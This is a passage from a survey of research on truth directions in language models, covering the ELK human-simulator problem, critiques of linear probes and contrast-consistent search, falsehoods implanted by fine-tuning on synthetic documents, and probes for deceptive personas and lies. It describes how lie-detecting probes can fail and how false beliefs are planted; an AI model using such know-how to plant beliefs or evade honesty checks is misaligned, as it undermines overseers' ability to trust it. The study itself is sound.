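The training data contain no cases where the labellers were fooled without knowing it, since nobody could knowingly label those correctly. On all other cases the direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers and so have identical loss, which means training does not favour the direct translator. Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them while the direct translator is marked wrong for answering correctly. One proposed remedy was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since the simulator gives the same answer in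 both cases above, but a reporter could earn that reward by randomizing its answers.

Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that training would produce the translator, since the predictor has to represent the situation anyway and translating that representation may be the most natural way to answer. But they wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, and they had no argument that ruled the simulator out.

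### The same problem for a linear probe

A linear probe is a very weak reporter. It computes only one weighted sum of the network's activations, so it can reproduce a labeller's verdict only if the network already computes that verdict and represents it along a direction. Representing the verdict would help a language model much more than a predictor trained on camera footage, because much of the text a language model learns to predict consists of people calling things true or false. The weakness of linear probes is therefore less of a protection against learning the labeller's judgments in language models than in the vault example.

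The two-feature toy model from earlier shows what label errors do. Let b be +1 or −1 for the network's own verdict and h be +1 or −1 for the verdict of a typical labeller, with

activation = b·u + h·w

where u and w are perpendicular and of length 1. When b and h always agree, the probe again points along u + w. Now suppose that the labels follow h, and that h differs from b on 2% of the sentences, equally often in each direction. The average value of b among sentences labelled true is then 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and the difference of means points along w + 0.96u. A true sentence that labellers wrongly reject scores 0.96 − 1 = −0.04, so the probe narrowly counts it as false. Logistic regression goes much further. On noise-free data like these it puts all its weight on w, because only w separates the labels perfectly, and the same sentence scores as firmly false as any other.

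Real activations are noisy, so a few bad labels would have a smaller effect. The errors also have to be ones the network can predict. Activations reflect a popular misconception but not a typing slip in a spreadsheet. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point to an example in the widely used statements that Azaria and Mitchell compiled. The science set includes the claim that humans have five senses, which most people would say but which is not unambiguously true.

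### What a successful probe shows

The main objection from the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann would hold even if every label were correct. A sentence is usable for training only if the network is in a position to know whether it is true and people can label it without dispute. Almost by definition, the truth about undisputed sentences is commonly believed and appears in many textbooks. A probe that detected whether a sentence is commonly believed, or whether it matches what many textbooks contain, would therefore do very well on them. High accuracy shows that the probe found one of many properties that correlate with truth in these sentences.

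Better data can rule out some of these rival explanations. For example, adding "Bats are blind", labelled false, helps rule out a probe that follows popular opinion, but not one that follows textbooks. Testing for the latter requires sentences on which the textbooks are wrong. Researchers need a better authority to label those sentences, and the probe may be following that authority instead. They can repeat this process only until they reach the best judges available. They cannot run the test on the questions people most want to use a probe for, because nobody knows the answers.

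The experiments in the same paper have held up less well than its argument. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on LLaMA 30B and tested them on negated statements, where five of six did worse than chance. Adding 550 labelled negations from another topic helped little. Bürger and colleagues found a direction that depends on whether a statement is affirmative or negated, which accounts for such failures. Correcting for it helps a probe handle negation but doesn't show which source's judgments the probe tracks.

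Dropping the labels doesn't avoid the difficulty. Contrast-consistent search asks only that a statement and its negation get probabilities that sum to one, and Levinstein and Herrmann point out that, for any property P a sentence might have,

Pr(x and P(x)) + Pr(not x, or not P(x)) = 1

If P is "commonly believed", then "x is true and commonly believed" satisfies the rule as well as "x is true" does. This rival is a little contrived, because the probe would have to compute one compound claim for the plain sentence and the opposite compound for its negation. "Most people believe it" is a simpler and more serious rival, because where nearly everyone takes a side, the share who believe a statement and the share who believe its negation add up to about one.

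They also ran the method on LLaMA 30B with plain statements and their negations. The linear probes reached losses of 0.002 to 0.004, lower than the 0.01 for a probe that outputs 0.9 for one statement in every pair and 0.1 for the other, but their accuracy was only 53% to 56%. So a probe's outputs can be confident and consistent while tracking something that has almost nothing to do with truth.

Herrmann and Levinstein argued that language models may have beliefs, because tracking the truth is useful for predicting text, just as an investor who cares only about profit still needs accurate beliefs about companies. Their follow-up, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), treats it as a serious possibility that models represent whether some sentences are true. It proposes four criteria for counting an internal representation as a belief: accuracy, use (the representation guides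 what the model does), coherence, and uniformity across topics. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) applies these criteria to probes. It finds that accuracy is strong in large models, steering reliably changes behaviour, coherence is moderate, and directions are consistent across topics when the training data are diverse.

These results are good evidence that the representation is real and that the model uses it. They are weaker evidence about whose judgment it represents. A well-learned representation of expert opinion would also be accurate, fairly coherent and the same across topics, and a network that predicts human text would use it constantly.

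### Picking out the network's own verdict

Burns, the inventor of contrast-consistent search, addressed this problem in a follow-up post in December 2022. He wrote that his results did not show that anyone could distinguish what a model believes from what a human would say. He guessed that the models of the time had only a feature meaning roughly "a human would call this true", and no separate one for their own beliefs. With that guess, he accepted the reference reading for the models he had tested.

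He expected this to change once models could correctly answer questions that people can't. Suppose a prompt contains several very hard questions with correct answers that no human could have supplied. A good enough predictor should continue with more correct answers, and representing whether an answer is actually true would help it do so. In the discussion below the post, he gave about a 75% to 80% chance that future models would represent truth in this way, or would do so after a modest change in prompting or training.

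Burns's plan for finding that feature assumed that a network computes only a few truth-like features for an ordinary sentence. It might compute whether the sentence is true and whether people would think so, but probably not whether Bill Gates would, unless the prompt mentions him. Researchers could then find all these features by searching repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Burns expected that one to three yes/no choices would then remain, and thought that even ten, or 1,024 candidates, would be manageable.

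The last step was to use questions that only a superhuman system could answer. On these, the feature for "what a human would say" should give a probability near 50%, while the feature for the network's own belief should give one near 0% or 100%. This test requires knowing that people can't answer the questions, but it doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

The method he meant to use is poorly suited to this test, because its loss penalizes the uncertainty the test looks for. A pair scored 0.6 and 0.4 has a consistency term of zero and a confidence term of 0.16, while a pair scored 0.99 and 0.01 has a confidence term of 0.0001. As Levinstein and Herrmann note, fitting pushes the probe toward extreme values however confident the network is. Fitting on easy questions and looking at the raw scores on hard ones could avoid this, but the result would then depend on how the probe behaves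 far from its training data. People can also be confident about things they don't know, so the test works only on questions where they really have no opinion either way.

Burns described a harder case, a feature for "what a misaligned AI would say", which would be as confident as the network's own belief. He suggested, as a sketch, that an AI that lies deliberately must mark its lies internally, which would make them easier to predict from its representations than from those of an honest system.

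Huben, who reviewed the paper on his blog, doubted the assumption that truth-like features are few. Models in the GPT family are very good at role-play, so a future one might hold hundreds of such features, including those of a superhuman anarcho-syndicalist and a superhuman liberal, which disagree in overlapping ways. The ignorance test would not work on these characters because they are all confident. A majority vote would fail too, since most of them may be wrong. Because the probe has an error rate of 29%, it would also be hard to tell its mistakes from real disagreements between features.

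He had a simpler complaint about the evidence. Burns and colleagues wanted to discover what the model knows, but they measured how often the probe gave the right answer. The two are the same only if the model's knowledge matches the answer key exactly. The reported 71.2% therefore measures agreement with an outside source, and a probe that perfectly reproduced the model's own mistakes would have scored lower.

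Huben also worried that subtracting each group's average activation from the "Yes" and "No" versions might not hide which was which. Take a feature that is +1 for "Yes" and −1 for "No", with the sign flipped at random 10% of the time. The "Yes" versions average 0.8, so subtracting the average leaves 0.2 for most of them and −1.8 for the flipped ones. The "No" versions end up at −0.2 and 1.8. The sign still identifies the last word 90% of the time. Burns replied by email that in practice the method did not seem to find such features. But Levinstein and Herrmann later found that in two of the three layers of LLaMA 30B they tested, probes with a small hidden layer learned to tell plain statements from negated ones despite the normalization.

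Researchers including Burns have continued to work on methods that don't use labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues report in *Unsupervised Elicitation* that their method is competitive with training on human labels for common misconceptions, mathematics and judgments of helpfulness. The method draws out a model's skills and does not look for a direction in its activations. Huben's complaint still applies, because the results are again compared with what people count as correct.

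### Falsehoods trained into a network

The implanted falsehoods in *Believe It or Not* test how far a probe follows a network's training when the facts stay the same.

For each false claim, the researchers wrote a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true, with background and consequences. One claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Other language models then turned the description into about 40,000 documents in many styles, including news articles, academic papers and textbooks. The researchers mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct further on the mixture, one claim at a time.

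They fitted a logistic regression probe to layer 35 of the altered model, using 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions unrelated to the implanted claim. Then they gave the probe the implanted answer and the correct answer to questions about the claim. They counted the implant as successful on a question only if the probe scored the implanted answer as true and the correct answer as false. This happened at a high rate for most claims.

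In a stricter test, the researchers checked whether any direction could still tell the implanted claims from real knowledge. They put 20 false and 20 true claims into the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and also tested 20 topics they had not implanted. They labelled everything by the actual facts, fitted a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each topic.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Ordinary probe (70B) | Stricter probe (8B) |
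|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly scored as true | Missed all of them |
| Recent event within the training data | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly scored as true | Missed three of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly scored as true | Detected |
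| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often still scored as false | Detected |

The first row is weak evidence of a change, because nothing in the original training contradicted those claims and the model often treated them as plausible beforehand. The middle rows are stronger evidence. The probe's output changed although the chemistry of Roman concrete did not, so the probe can't be tracking the facts directly. The credence reading and the reference reading both fit this result, because the documents also changed the network's picture of what textbooks and newspapers contain.

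The stricter probe was trained on labels that followed the outside facts where the implants contradicted them, a conflict that ordinary true/false sentences lack. For blatant and subtle errors, it found a direction along which the falsehoods still scored as false, but it found no such direction for most of the plausible ones. The probe could recover an outside source's verdict only where the network had kept some trace of it, or of something correlated with it.

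The trace need not be disbelief. The researchers analysed the stricter probe with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits an activation into more interpretable features, and found that the probe relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have relied on this difference. The researchers also implanted true claims, which controlled for some such artefacts, though perhaps not all.

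The model's behaviour on the brittle claims was also inconsistent. When trained on inverse cube gravity, it used that law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to find errors in a text that stated it. Whether the network "believes" the law therefore has no clear answer, and a single probe score would not show the inconsistency.

The researchers also wrote system prompts, the instructions that set up a conversation, to be as convincing as possible. The best of them inverted the ordinary probe on most claims, much as the training had. But when the instructions then told the model to answer by common sense and first principles, the prompted model largely dropped the falsehood, while the model trained on documents largely kept it. The researchers took this to mean that the prompted model's underlying belief had not changed. If they are right, the ordinary probe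 scored as true a claim that the network did not really believe. A fixed picture of what textbooks hold doesn't explain this result either, since the prompt changed the probe's output without changing what textbooks say.

### A sentence that no probe can score correctly

In *Truth is not a direction*, Jansma argues more generally that no probe could track truth itself. The argument adapts a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski, who showed that a sufficiently expressive language can't contain a complete definition of truth for its own sentences. Suppose a probe is given the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the probe returns TRUE, the sentence is false, and if it returns FALSE, the sentence is true, so the probe is wrong either way. English can describe any probe that a person can define, so there is a sentence like this for every such probe.

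Letting the probe return degrees of truth between 0 and 1 helps only with the simplest cases. For "This sentence is not true", a score of x requires x = 1 − x, so 0.5 is consistent. But no score is consistent for a sentence claiming that its own score is below 0.5. Any score below 0.5 makes the sentence completely true, so it should score 1, and any score of 0.5 or more makes it completely false, so it should score 0.

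Jansma also tried the construction on a small probe for Qwen3.5-4B, fitted to 120 labelled sentences. The probe was 94% accurate on 36 new sentences, and its only errors were in arithmetic. Its scores on the paradoxical sentences followed no pattern. The probe correctly scored "This sentence is written in English", so self-reference alone was not the cause.

The construction is sound, but it bears very little on ordinary factual statements. It guarantees that a probe fails to capture the truth of certain sentences about the probe itself. It doesn't show how often a probe errs on subjects like cities or chemistry, and Jansma says that truth probes can still be useful. A careful human judge has the same problem with a sentence about that judge's own verdict. A probe that could abstain would avoid asserting anything wrong. If it abstained on a sentence stating that the probe labels it FALSE,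 the sentence would be false, and the probe would only have failed to label it.

The argument also doesn't help choose between the readings, because t fails on the paradoxical sentence in the same way whether it tracks the network's credence, the labellers' verdict or a speaker's belief. The argument does rule out a direction that gives the correct verdict on every sentence, but the implanted falsehoods had already made that idea untenable for more ordinary reasons.

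## The view that the direction carries the belief of a simulated speaker

On this view, the truth direction represents what the author or character behind a text believes. The argument is that people wrote most of the training text, and they disagree about vaccines, gods, products and history. A network can therefore predict their next words better if it can infer what sort of person is writing and what that person thinks.

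In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) turned this idea into two claims about agents, by which he means anyone with beliefs and goals who produces text. The first is that language models, while predicting text, sometimes form rough and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the agent who wrote it. The second is that these representations then influence what the model writes, much as a person's beliefs influence what that person writes. His example is a text claiming that rutabagas are sentient. As with the moon-landing hoax text that Ravfogel and colleagues describe, the model can continue it well only by estimating what else such an author believes.

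### An encyclopedia with no facts behind it

Andreas demonstrated the mechanism on an invented encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both sets, even where the sets contradict each other. Each article lists ten propositions that its author believes but does not state the author's type. Andreas trained a small recurrent network, an older design that reads text one item at a time, on 10,000 of these articles.

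Of the articles the network wrote, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the other 36% only with an O-type author, close to the equal thirds in the data. A linear probe on the activation at the fifth token identified the author's type in new articles with 98% accuracy, which is about as well as any reader could do. If the two belief sets are equally large and don't overlap, and each token is one proposition, an O-type author opens with five A propositions or five B propositions one time in sixteen. Nobody could tell such an opening from the work of an A-type or B-type author. O-type authors write a third of the articles, so even the best possible reader would get 1 in 48 articles wrong, or about 2%. When Andreas started the network from the average activation for A-type articles, it wrote A-type propositions 89% of the time.

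If a researcher labelled the A propositions as true and fitted a truth probe, the probe would very probably work. But it could only be detecting which kind of author writes such sentences, because the encyclopedia doesn't describe any world. Andreas argued more generally, in a footnote, that if people with incompatible beliefs wrote the training text, we have no reason to expect the network as a whole to have a belief about any proposition, since beliefs exist only for the individual agents it models in context.

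The encyclopedia shows that a network can represent the beliefs of the people who wrote its training text without having an opinion of its own, but not that networks trained on real text lack one. Andreas gave the A and B camps equal numbers, so the training text didn't favor either. In real text, most simple questions get one answer much more often than any other, and the credence reading depends on this imbalance.

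Andreas also cited evidence from real models, including results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that Lin and colleagues wrote so that the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, a language model answered about 38% of them truthfully. With a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", the figure rose to 58%, and with a prompt full of conspiracy theories it fell below 20%. Neither prompt contained information about the test questions, so the choice of speaker changed the answers. This supports the second claim, that inferred speakers steer output, but it is less useful for interpreting truth directions, because a network with its own firm estimate of the facts could also answer differently for different speakers.

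### Agents and personas

A network that models individual authors must also predict what an author believes about subjects that author never discussed. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that it does this by grouping authors. They keep Andreas's notion of an agent, which produces text based on a set of propositions it believes. A persona is a hidden variable, learned in training, that clusters agents with similar output. If most agents in a cluster believe a proposition, the network can infer that a member who has never mentioned it believes it too.

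Their persona hypothesis makes two claims. The first is that some agents are more truthful than others and that the truthful ones share recognisable features, so a network can cluster them into a truthful persona. Wikipedia and scientific journals, for instance, share a formal tone and a habit of citing sources. The second is that the network can distinguish true statements from false ones, and write truthfully on new topics, because it models this persona. If its training text covers a topic only in journals, the network can still predict that Wikipedia would agree with them. Unlike the co-occurrence account of Ravfogel and colleagues, the hypothesis requires the network to group the people who write true statements.

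If the hypothesis is right, a truth direction might separate what members of the truthful cluster tend to say from what others say. It would look like a direction for truth because the cluster is usually right. Joshi and colleagues looked for the persona in a real model, then trained small networks on artificial data where they could include or remove the truthful cluster.

### Predicting truthfulness from the question alone

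If a model infers a speaker from the text so far, its activations should show, before it writes any of its answer, whether the answer will be truthful. "Why is the COVID vaccine so deadly?" suggests that the asker already thinks the vaccine is deadly, and a model that answers in line with that belief will give a false answer. "Are COVID vaccines safe for humans?" doesn't suggest that the asker holds this belief.

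Joshi and colleagues put the TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, an early LLaMA model that Stanford researchers had trained to follow instructions. They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, then let the model answer. GPT-judge, an OpenAI model fine-tuned to grade TruthfulQA answers, labelled each answer truthful or untruthful. They trained a linear probe on half of the questions to predict the label from the activation, and tested it on the other half.

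The probe's score is its weighted F1, which combines how often its predictions are right with how many cases of each kind it finds. Averaged over 20 random splits, the score peaked at about 65% at layer 17. A probe on a token from the instructions, before the question, did no better than guessing, and the score rose as more of the question appeared. The score reached 80% on history questions but never exceeded 55% on questions about stereotypes. A probe on the last token of the finished answer did only slightly better than one on the question.

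The signal is real but modest. The researchers put the probe's accuracy at no more than about 70%. In a related test, about 39% of Alpaca's answers were truthful. At that rate, always predicting an untruthful answer would be right about 61% of the time, and a coin flip would score roughly 50% on weighted F1.

It is also unclear what the probe detects. The model hasn't made a statement yet, so the probe can't be classifying one. It might be detecting the inferred speaker, as hypothesized, but it might also be detecting loaded wording or how hard the question is. Joshi and colleagues showed that the probe beat chance within most topics, so it was not relying on topic alone, but they didn't compare it with a classifier given only the text of the question.

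Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, made that comparison on six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, using ordinary trivia instead of questions written to mislead. Their internal direction was the difference between a model's average activations on questions it went on to answer correctly and on those it got wrong. The text-only classifier was given just a numerical summary of each question from a separate OpenAI model. On new questions from the same trivia set, this classifier beat the internal direction for five of the six models. For Llama 3.1 8B, its AUROC was 0.852, against 0.804 for the direction. Joshi and colleagues also tested their probe on new questions from a single dataset, so their 65% may not require the model to have inferred anything about a speaker.

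The internal direction did better than the text-only classifier when the subject changed. On questions asking which country a city is in, it scored 0.880 for Llama 3.3 70B, compared with 0.672 for the classifier. It failed on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, scoring between 0.50 and 0.60. Questions to which models replied "I don't know" fell mostly at the far negative end of the direction, beyond the questions they answered incorrectly, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the direction tracks the model's confidence. A question about where Hungerford is gives almost no evidence of the asker's beliefs, so a network can predict whether it will answer correctly without inferring a persona.

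*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Its probes, fitted to activations from before the answer, predict both how difficult people find a question and whether the model will succeed. Neither result proves that Alpaca's signal was confidence, because TruthfulQA targets misconceptions that a model may hold confidently. But given both results, the question-only probe is weak evidence for personas.

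### Training on one set of misconceptions and testing on another

Joshi and colleagues next fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the remaining 164. The questions are factually unrelated. For example, learning that blood type doesn't affect personality doesn't help a model judge whether one cold day disproves climate change. The researchers therefore attributed any improvement on the test questions to a shift in persona. They also trained a copy on false answers and two control copies on the same number of examples from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and MS MARCO, a collection of search queries with answers. They added 83 test questions from BigBench's misconceptions set. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers.

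| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, GPT-judge | TruthfulQA, human graders | BigBench misconceptions, human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

A toy calculation shows why the hypothesis predicts the first three rows. Suppose that on misleading questions Alpaca simulates a truthful character 40% of the time and a misled one otherwise, and that the truthful character is right 90% of the time and the misled one 5%. The overall chance of a true answer is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.39. After one true answer, Bayes' rule raises the chance that the character is the truthful one to 0.36/0.39 ≈ 0.92, and the chance of a true answer to the next misleading question, whatever its subject, to about 0.83. After one false answer, the chance of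 a true answer to the next one falls to about 0.11. A correct answer to an ordinary trivia question doesn't change these chances if both characters are equally likely to get it right.

Other results fit the idea that fine-tuning selects a character the network already has. Truthfulness improved by a similar amount on whole categories left out of training, such as misconceptions or specialised subjects like law and nutrition. Training on 20% of the data worked as well as training on 80%. Without any training, about twenty examples in the prompt also improved truthfulness substantially, though ten did not.

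The transfer to BigBench is weaker. Training on true answers raised the score by only about 5 points, less than the test's margin of error of more than 10, while training on false answers cut it by about 23. Training on TriviaQA, one of the controls, lowered truthfulness by about 15 points according to both GPT-judge and the human graders, although its answers are correct and the paper describes the controls as similar to the untrained model. One possible reason is that trivia teaches a model to answer a question as asked, while many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption that the model should reject. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "no" is often the right answer on TruthfulQA. A learned habit of rejecting or accepting the premise would carry over from one misconception to another even if the network had no model of a truthful person.

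Even if fine-tuning selects a persona, the result fits the credence reading too. A network with its own estimate of the facts could learn to report that estimate or to repeat common errors, and either habit would generalise across topics. The experiment measures what Alpaca wrote and doesn't test how a truth probe would score a false statement that the current speaker believes.

### Arithmetic in which every operator has two meanings

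Joshi and colleagues then built a small synthetic dataset in which they knew every speaker's beliefs. Each line of the training text names a speaker and gives an equation, and every operator has a "true" meaning and a "false" one. In one version, the true meaning of an operator takes the first two digits of x + x, and the false meaning adds the last digit of x + y to the first two digits of y. For x = 57 and y = 12, the true answer is 11, since x + x is 114. The false answer is 21, since x + y is 69 and 9 + 12 = 21.

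To write a line, the program picks an agent, an operator and two numbers at random. It then uses the operator's true meaning with a probability that depends on both the agent and the operator. The probability is above 0.8 if the agent is truthful about that operator and below 0.2 if not. The researchers trained four-layer transformers on this text.

The first experiment had four agents and between 8 and 20 operators. In the world with a truthful persona, agents A and B were truthful about every operator, and C and D were untruthful about all of them. In the world without one, each agent was truthful about a different quarter of the operators, so no agent was reliable overall. The researchers fitted a linear probe to the activation at the equals sign, before the answer, to predict whether the network would answer truthfully. They trained the probe on half of the operators and tested it on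 the other half. For every number of operators, it scored higher in the world with a truthful persona. Without one, its scores varied widely between runs.

The experiment's design nearly guarantees this result. The network reads the agent's name at the start of the line, and in the world with a truthful persona, the name alone is enough to predict whether the answer will be true. The probe could succeed by learning that lines starting with A or B are true, even if the network had not grouped A and B together. In the world without a persona, no rule based on names could carry over to new operators. True answers are also more common with the persona, because two of the four agents use the true meaning of any given operator, while only one does without it.

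The second experiment tests grouping more directly. It has seven agents and four operators. Agents A, B and C appear with all four operators, but D, E, F and G appear only with the first three, so the network has to infer their beliefs about the fourth. In the world with a truthful persona, A and B are truthful about every operator and C about none. On the first three operators, D is always untruthful, G is always truthful, and E and F are in between. When tested on the fourth operator, the network used the true meaning for G and the false one for D, and these results varied much less between runs than those for E and F.

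In the other world, A, B and C were each truthful about only two of the four operators, with little overlap. The pattern disappeared, and the network generalised untruthfully for G, the most truthful of the four agents. Joshi and colleagues explain that the fully trained agent most similar to G used the false meaning of the fourth operator. The network apparently copied that meaning for G. This is good evidence for the grouping mechanism, at least when each line names its agent.

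The label "true" is largely arbitrary in this world. Each operator has two meanings of similar complexity, and the researchers chose which one to call true. If they had swapped the labels in the four-agent world, C and D would have been the truthful agents, with no change to the training text. A direction that separates A and B from C and D therefore tracks group membership. In real text, the most accurate group's claims also match the world, but the network would need some other source of evidence to learn that.

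### The network keeps the answer its speaker rejects

Another result is partly evidence against the speaker view. The researchers tested whether the network first settles on a persona and then computes that persona's answer, or computes both answers and picks one. Using the network trained with a truthful persona, they fitted two linear probes to the last layer's activation at the equals sign, one to predict the true answer and the other to predict the false answer. Control probes predicted the answer that a different operator would have given. The researchers tested all of the probes on the fourth operator, and the table gives the probes' accuracy in percent.

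| Agent named in the line | True answer | Control for true | False answer | Control for false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (untruthful) | 92.7 | 47.8 | 96.4 | 24.6 |
| E | 91.9 | 45.4 | 94.7 | 25.0 |
| F | 97.8 | 45.3 | 90.8 | 25.0 |
| G (truthful) | 100 | 46.3 | 79.3 | 23.9 |

A probe can recover the true answer 93% of the time even when the untruthful speaker D is in the line. This counts against a pure speaker reading, on which the network represents only what the current speaker believes. The network therefore represents an answer the speaker rejects, and a truth direction could in principle follow that answer. Joshi and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why fine-tuning makes models truthful so easily, since training only has to change which answer the model picks.

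The result doesn't establish the credence reading either. The false answer is present as well, and nothing in the experiment shows that the network marks one of the two as its own view. The speaker also affected which answer was easier to read. It was the false answer for D and E and the true answer for F and G.

Much of the finding may also come from how the data were made. Even a truthful agent could use the false meaning up to a fifth of the time, and an untruthful agent could use the true meaning just as often. To predict such text well, the network has to assign some probability to both answers, whoever is speaking, and it prepares its prediction in the last layer. Agents that were always truthful or always untruthful would have made a harder test. Joshi and colleagues left larger models to future work.

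### Whether truth needs a truthful group

The strong form of the persona hypothesis is that networks can separate true from false only if truthful agents form a cluster. Joshi and colleagues listed several ways in which their arithmetic data differs from real text. Real text doesn't identify its author with a name token, truthful people don't agree on everything, and falsehoods may be harder to compute than truths. They also allowed that a network might cluster statements using fact-checkers' labels, and said their definition of a persona was broad enough to cover this, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute.

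A more recent experiment used no agents. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained networks from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, with nothing to identify an author. He then calculated the correct solution's share of the total probability the network gave to that solution and every wrong solution his program could have produced. A network that only copied the frequencies in its training text would score exactly 50%.

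When the errors were random, the correct solution's share was 59.0% in a network of 86 million parameters, though smaller networks showed no preference for it. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, it was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every network size, and Krestnikov attributes most of the shortfall below 50% to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. In larger networks, of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the share fell from 55% to 43% when a learnable pattern determined the choice of error.

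A network can therefore learn to favor correct answers somewhat without truthful people to imitate, which counts against the strong form of the hypothesis. But the preference disappeared when the errors were consistent, except in one test with a differently built rule. That fits the arithmetic experiment, where the false meanings are as regular as the true ones. A conspiracy theory that many people repeat in the same form is more like a consistent rule than a random slip. Krestnikov measured only the networks' predictions, so his results don't show whether their activations contain a truth direction.

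### Whether the shared features are superficial

Joshi and colleagues acknowledged that they had shown only that there are features a network could use to cluster truthful agents, and that they did not know what those features are. If the features are tone and vocabulary, a truth direction could partly measure whether a sentence sounds like an encyclopedia.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tests a related worry. Its prompts contain claims that are obviously true or false, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", followed by questions about surprising truths and common misconceptions. One surprising truth is that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that had learned only what sounds true would do badly on these questions. During pre-training, the models switched back and forth between following what is true and following what sounds true, so more training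 didn't steadily improve them. The test concerns a model's answers, but it suggests that a probe fitted to obvious sentences could track either property, depending on which training checkpoint researchers use.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) instead changes the surface form of statements by adding typos and odd punctuation, rearranging the word order, or translating them into French and Spanish. It argues that representations of truthfulness depend on a superficial resemblance to the training text. The persona hypothesis can explain some of this, since a badly spelled claim may well come from a less careful writer. It explains the effect of translation less well, because a French encyclopedia is no less reliable than an English one. Both accounts also have to allow for the simpler possibility that the network understands unusual text less well.

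### Directions built from role-play

Mahadik and Skapars (2026) deliberately build persona directions in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, drawing on the persona hypothesis and the persona selection model, a related account of how chatbots come to play their assistant character. They asked Llama 3.2 3B to play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and a fact-checker. They averaged the activations over each character's answers to get one point per character. The honest and deceptive characters separated cleanly along the main axis of variation, with the default assistant close to the honest group.

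The difference between the two groups' averages, computed without any labelled lies, did better than chance on five deception datasets that were not used to compute it. Probes restricted to the three main persona axes also transferred between datasets better than ordinary probes in most cases, and an 8-billion-parameter model gave broadly similar results. This is the best evidence so far that networks represent the kind of speaker they are simulating in a form that generalizes to new situations. But these characters differ in honesty rather than in belief, since a spin doctor and a whistleblower may agree completely about the facts.

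In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) applied the method to larger models, including Llama 3.3 70B, and added characters who deny knowing things they do know. The resulting direction ranked lies above honest answers more reliably than probes trained on a single dataset for three of four models, but failed for Qwen. Their most revealing test used a dataset in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. Of Llama's 139 lies in that dataset, 125 were such denials, so checking only whether a reply denied knowledge, without using any activations, gave an AUROC of 0.916.

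To remove that shortcut, the researchers kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. At the middle layer, the main persona directions did no better than random directions could on Llama and Qwen. On Gemma they only reached the edge of the random directions' range, and on Mistral one of them exceeded it. For this kind of lie, the apparent signal of deception came mostly from the wording of the reply.

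Al Zami and colleagues also built a direction without any characters. They gave the model 60 questions it could answer and 60 that nobody could, followed each with the same scripted denial, and took the difference between the average activations. This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials clearly on two models and narrowly on a third, but not on the fourth. A text classifier could tell the two sets of questions apart 95% of the time, so the difference in activations may partly reflect the questions themselves. With a second set of matched question pairs, the classifier's accuracy fell to 86%, and the direction built from that set met all 11 criteria they had fixed in advance. On at least some models, the activations seem to contain some information about whether the network knows an answer, which directions built from role-play largely do not capture.

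## Whether a probe picks up an opinion stated in the text

One way to test whether a truth direction represents a speaker's belief is to write someone's opinion into the prompt and check whether a probe follows it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) did this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* for methods that use no labels, mainly contrast-consistent search (CCS). They proved that CCS's consistency rule can't single out truth, and found prompts for which the probes tracked the opinion of an invented character named Alice rather than the correct answer.

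### Why consistency can't single out truth

Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest. Define a probe that outputs h for the "Yes" version of a question and 1 − h for the "No" version. The two terms of the CCS loss are then

consistency term = (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = 0

confidence term = (the smaller of h and 1 − h)² = 0

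The confidence term is zero because one of h and 1 − h is always 0. The probe therefore reaches the lowest possible loss, and its verdict on every question is h. The proof does not depend on what h means.

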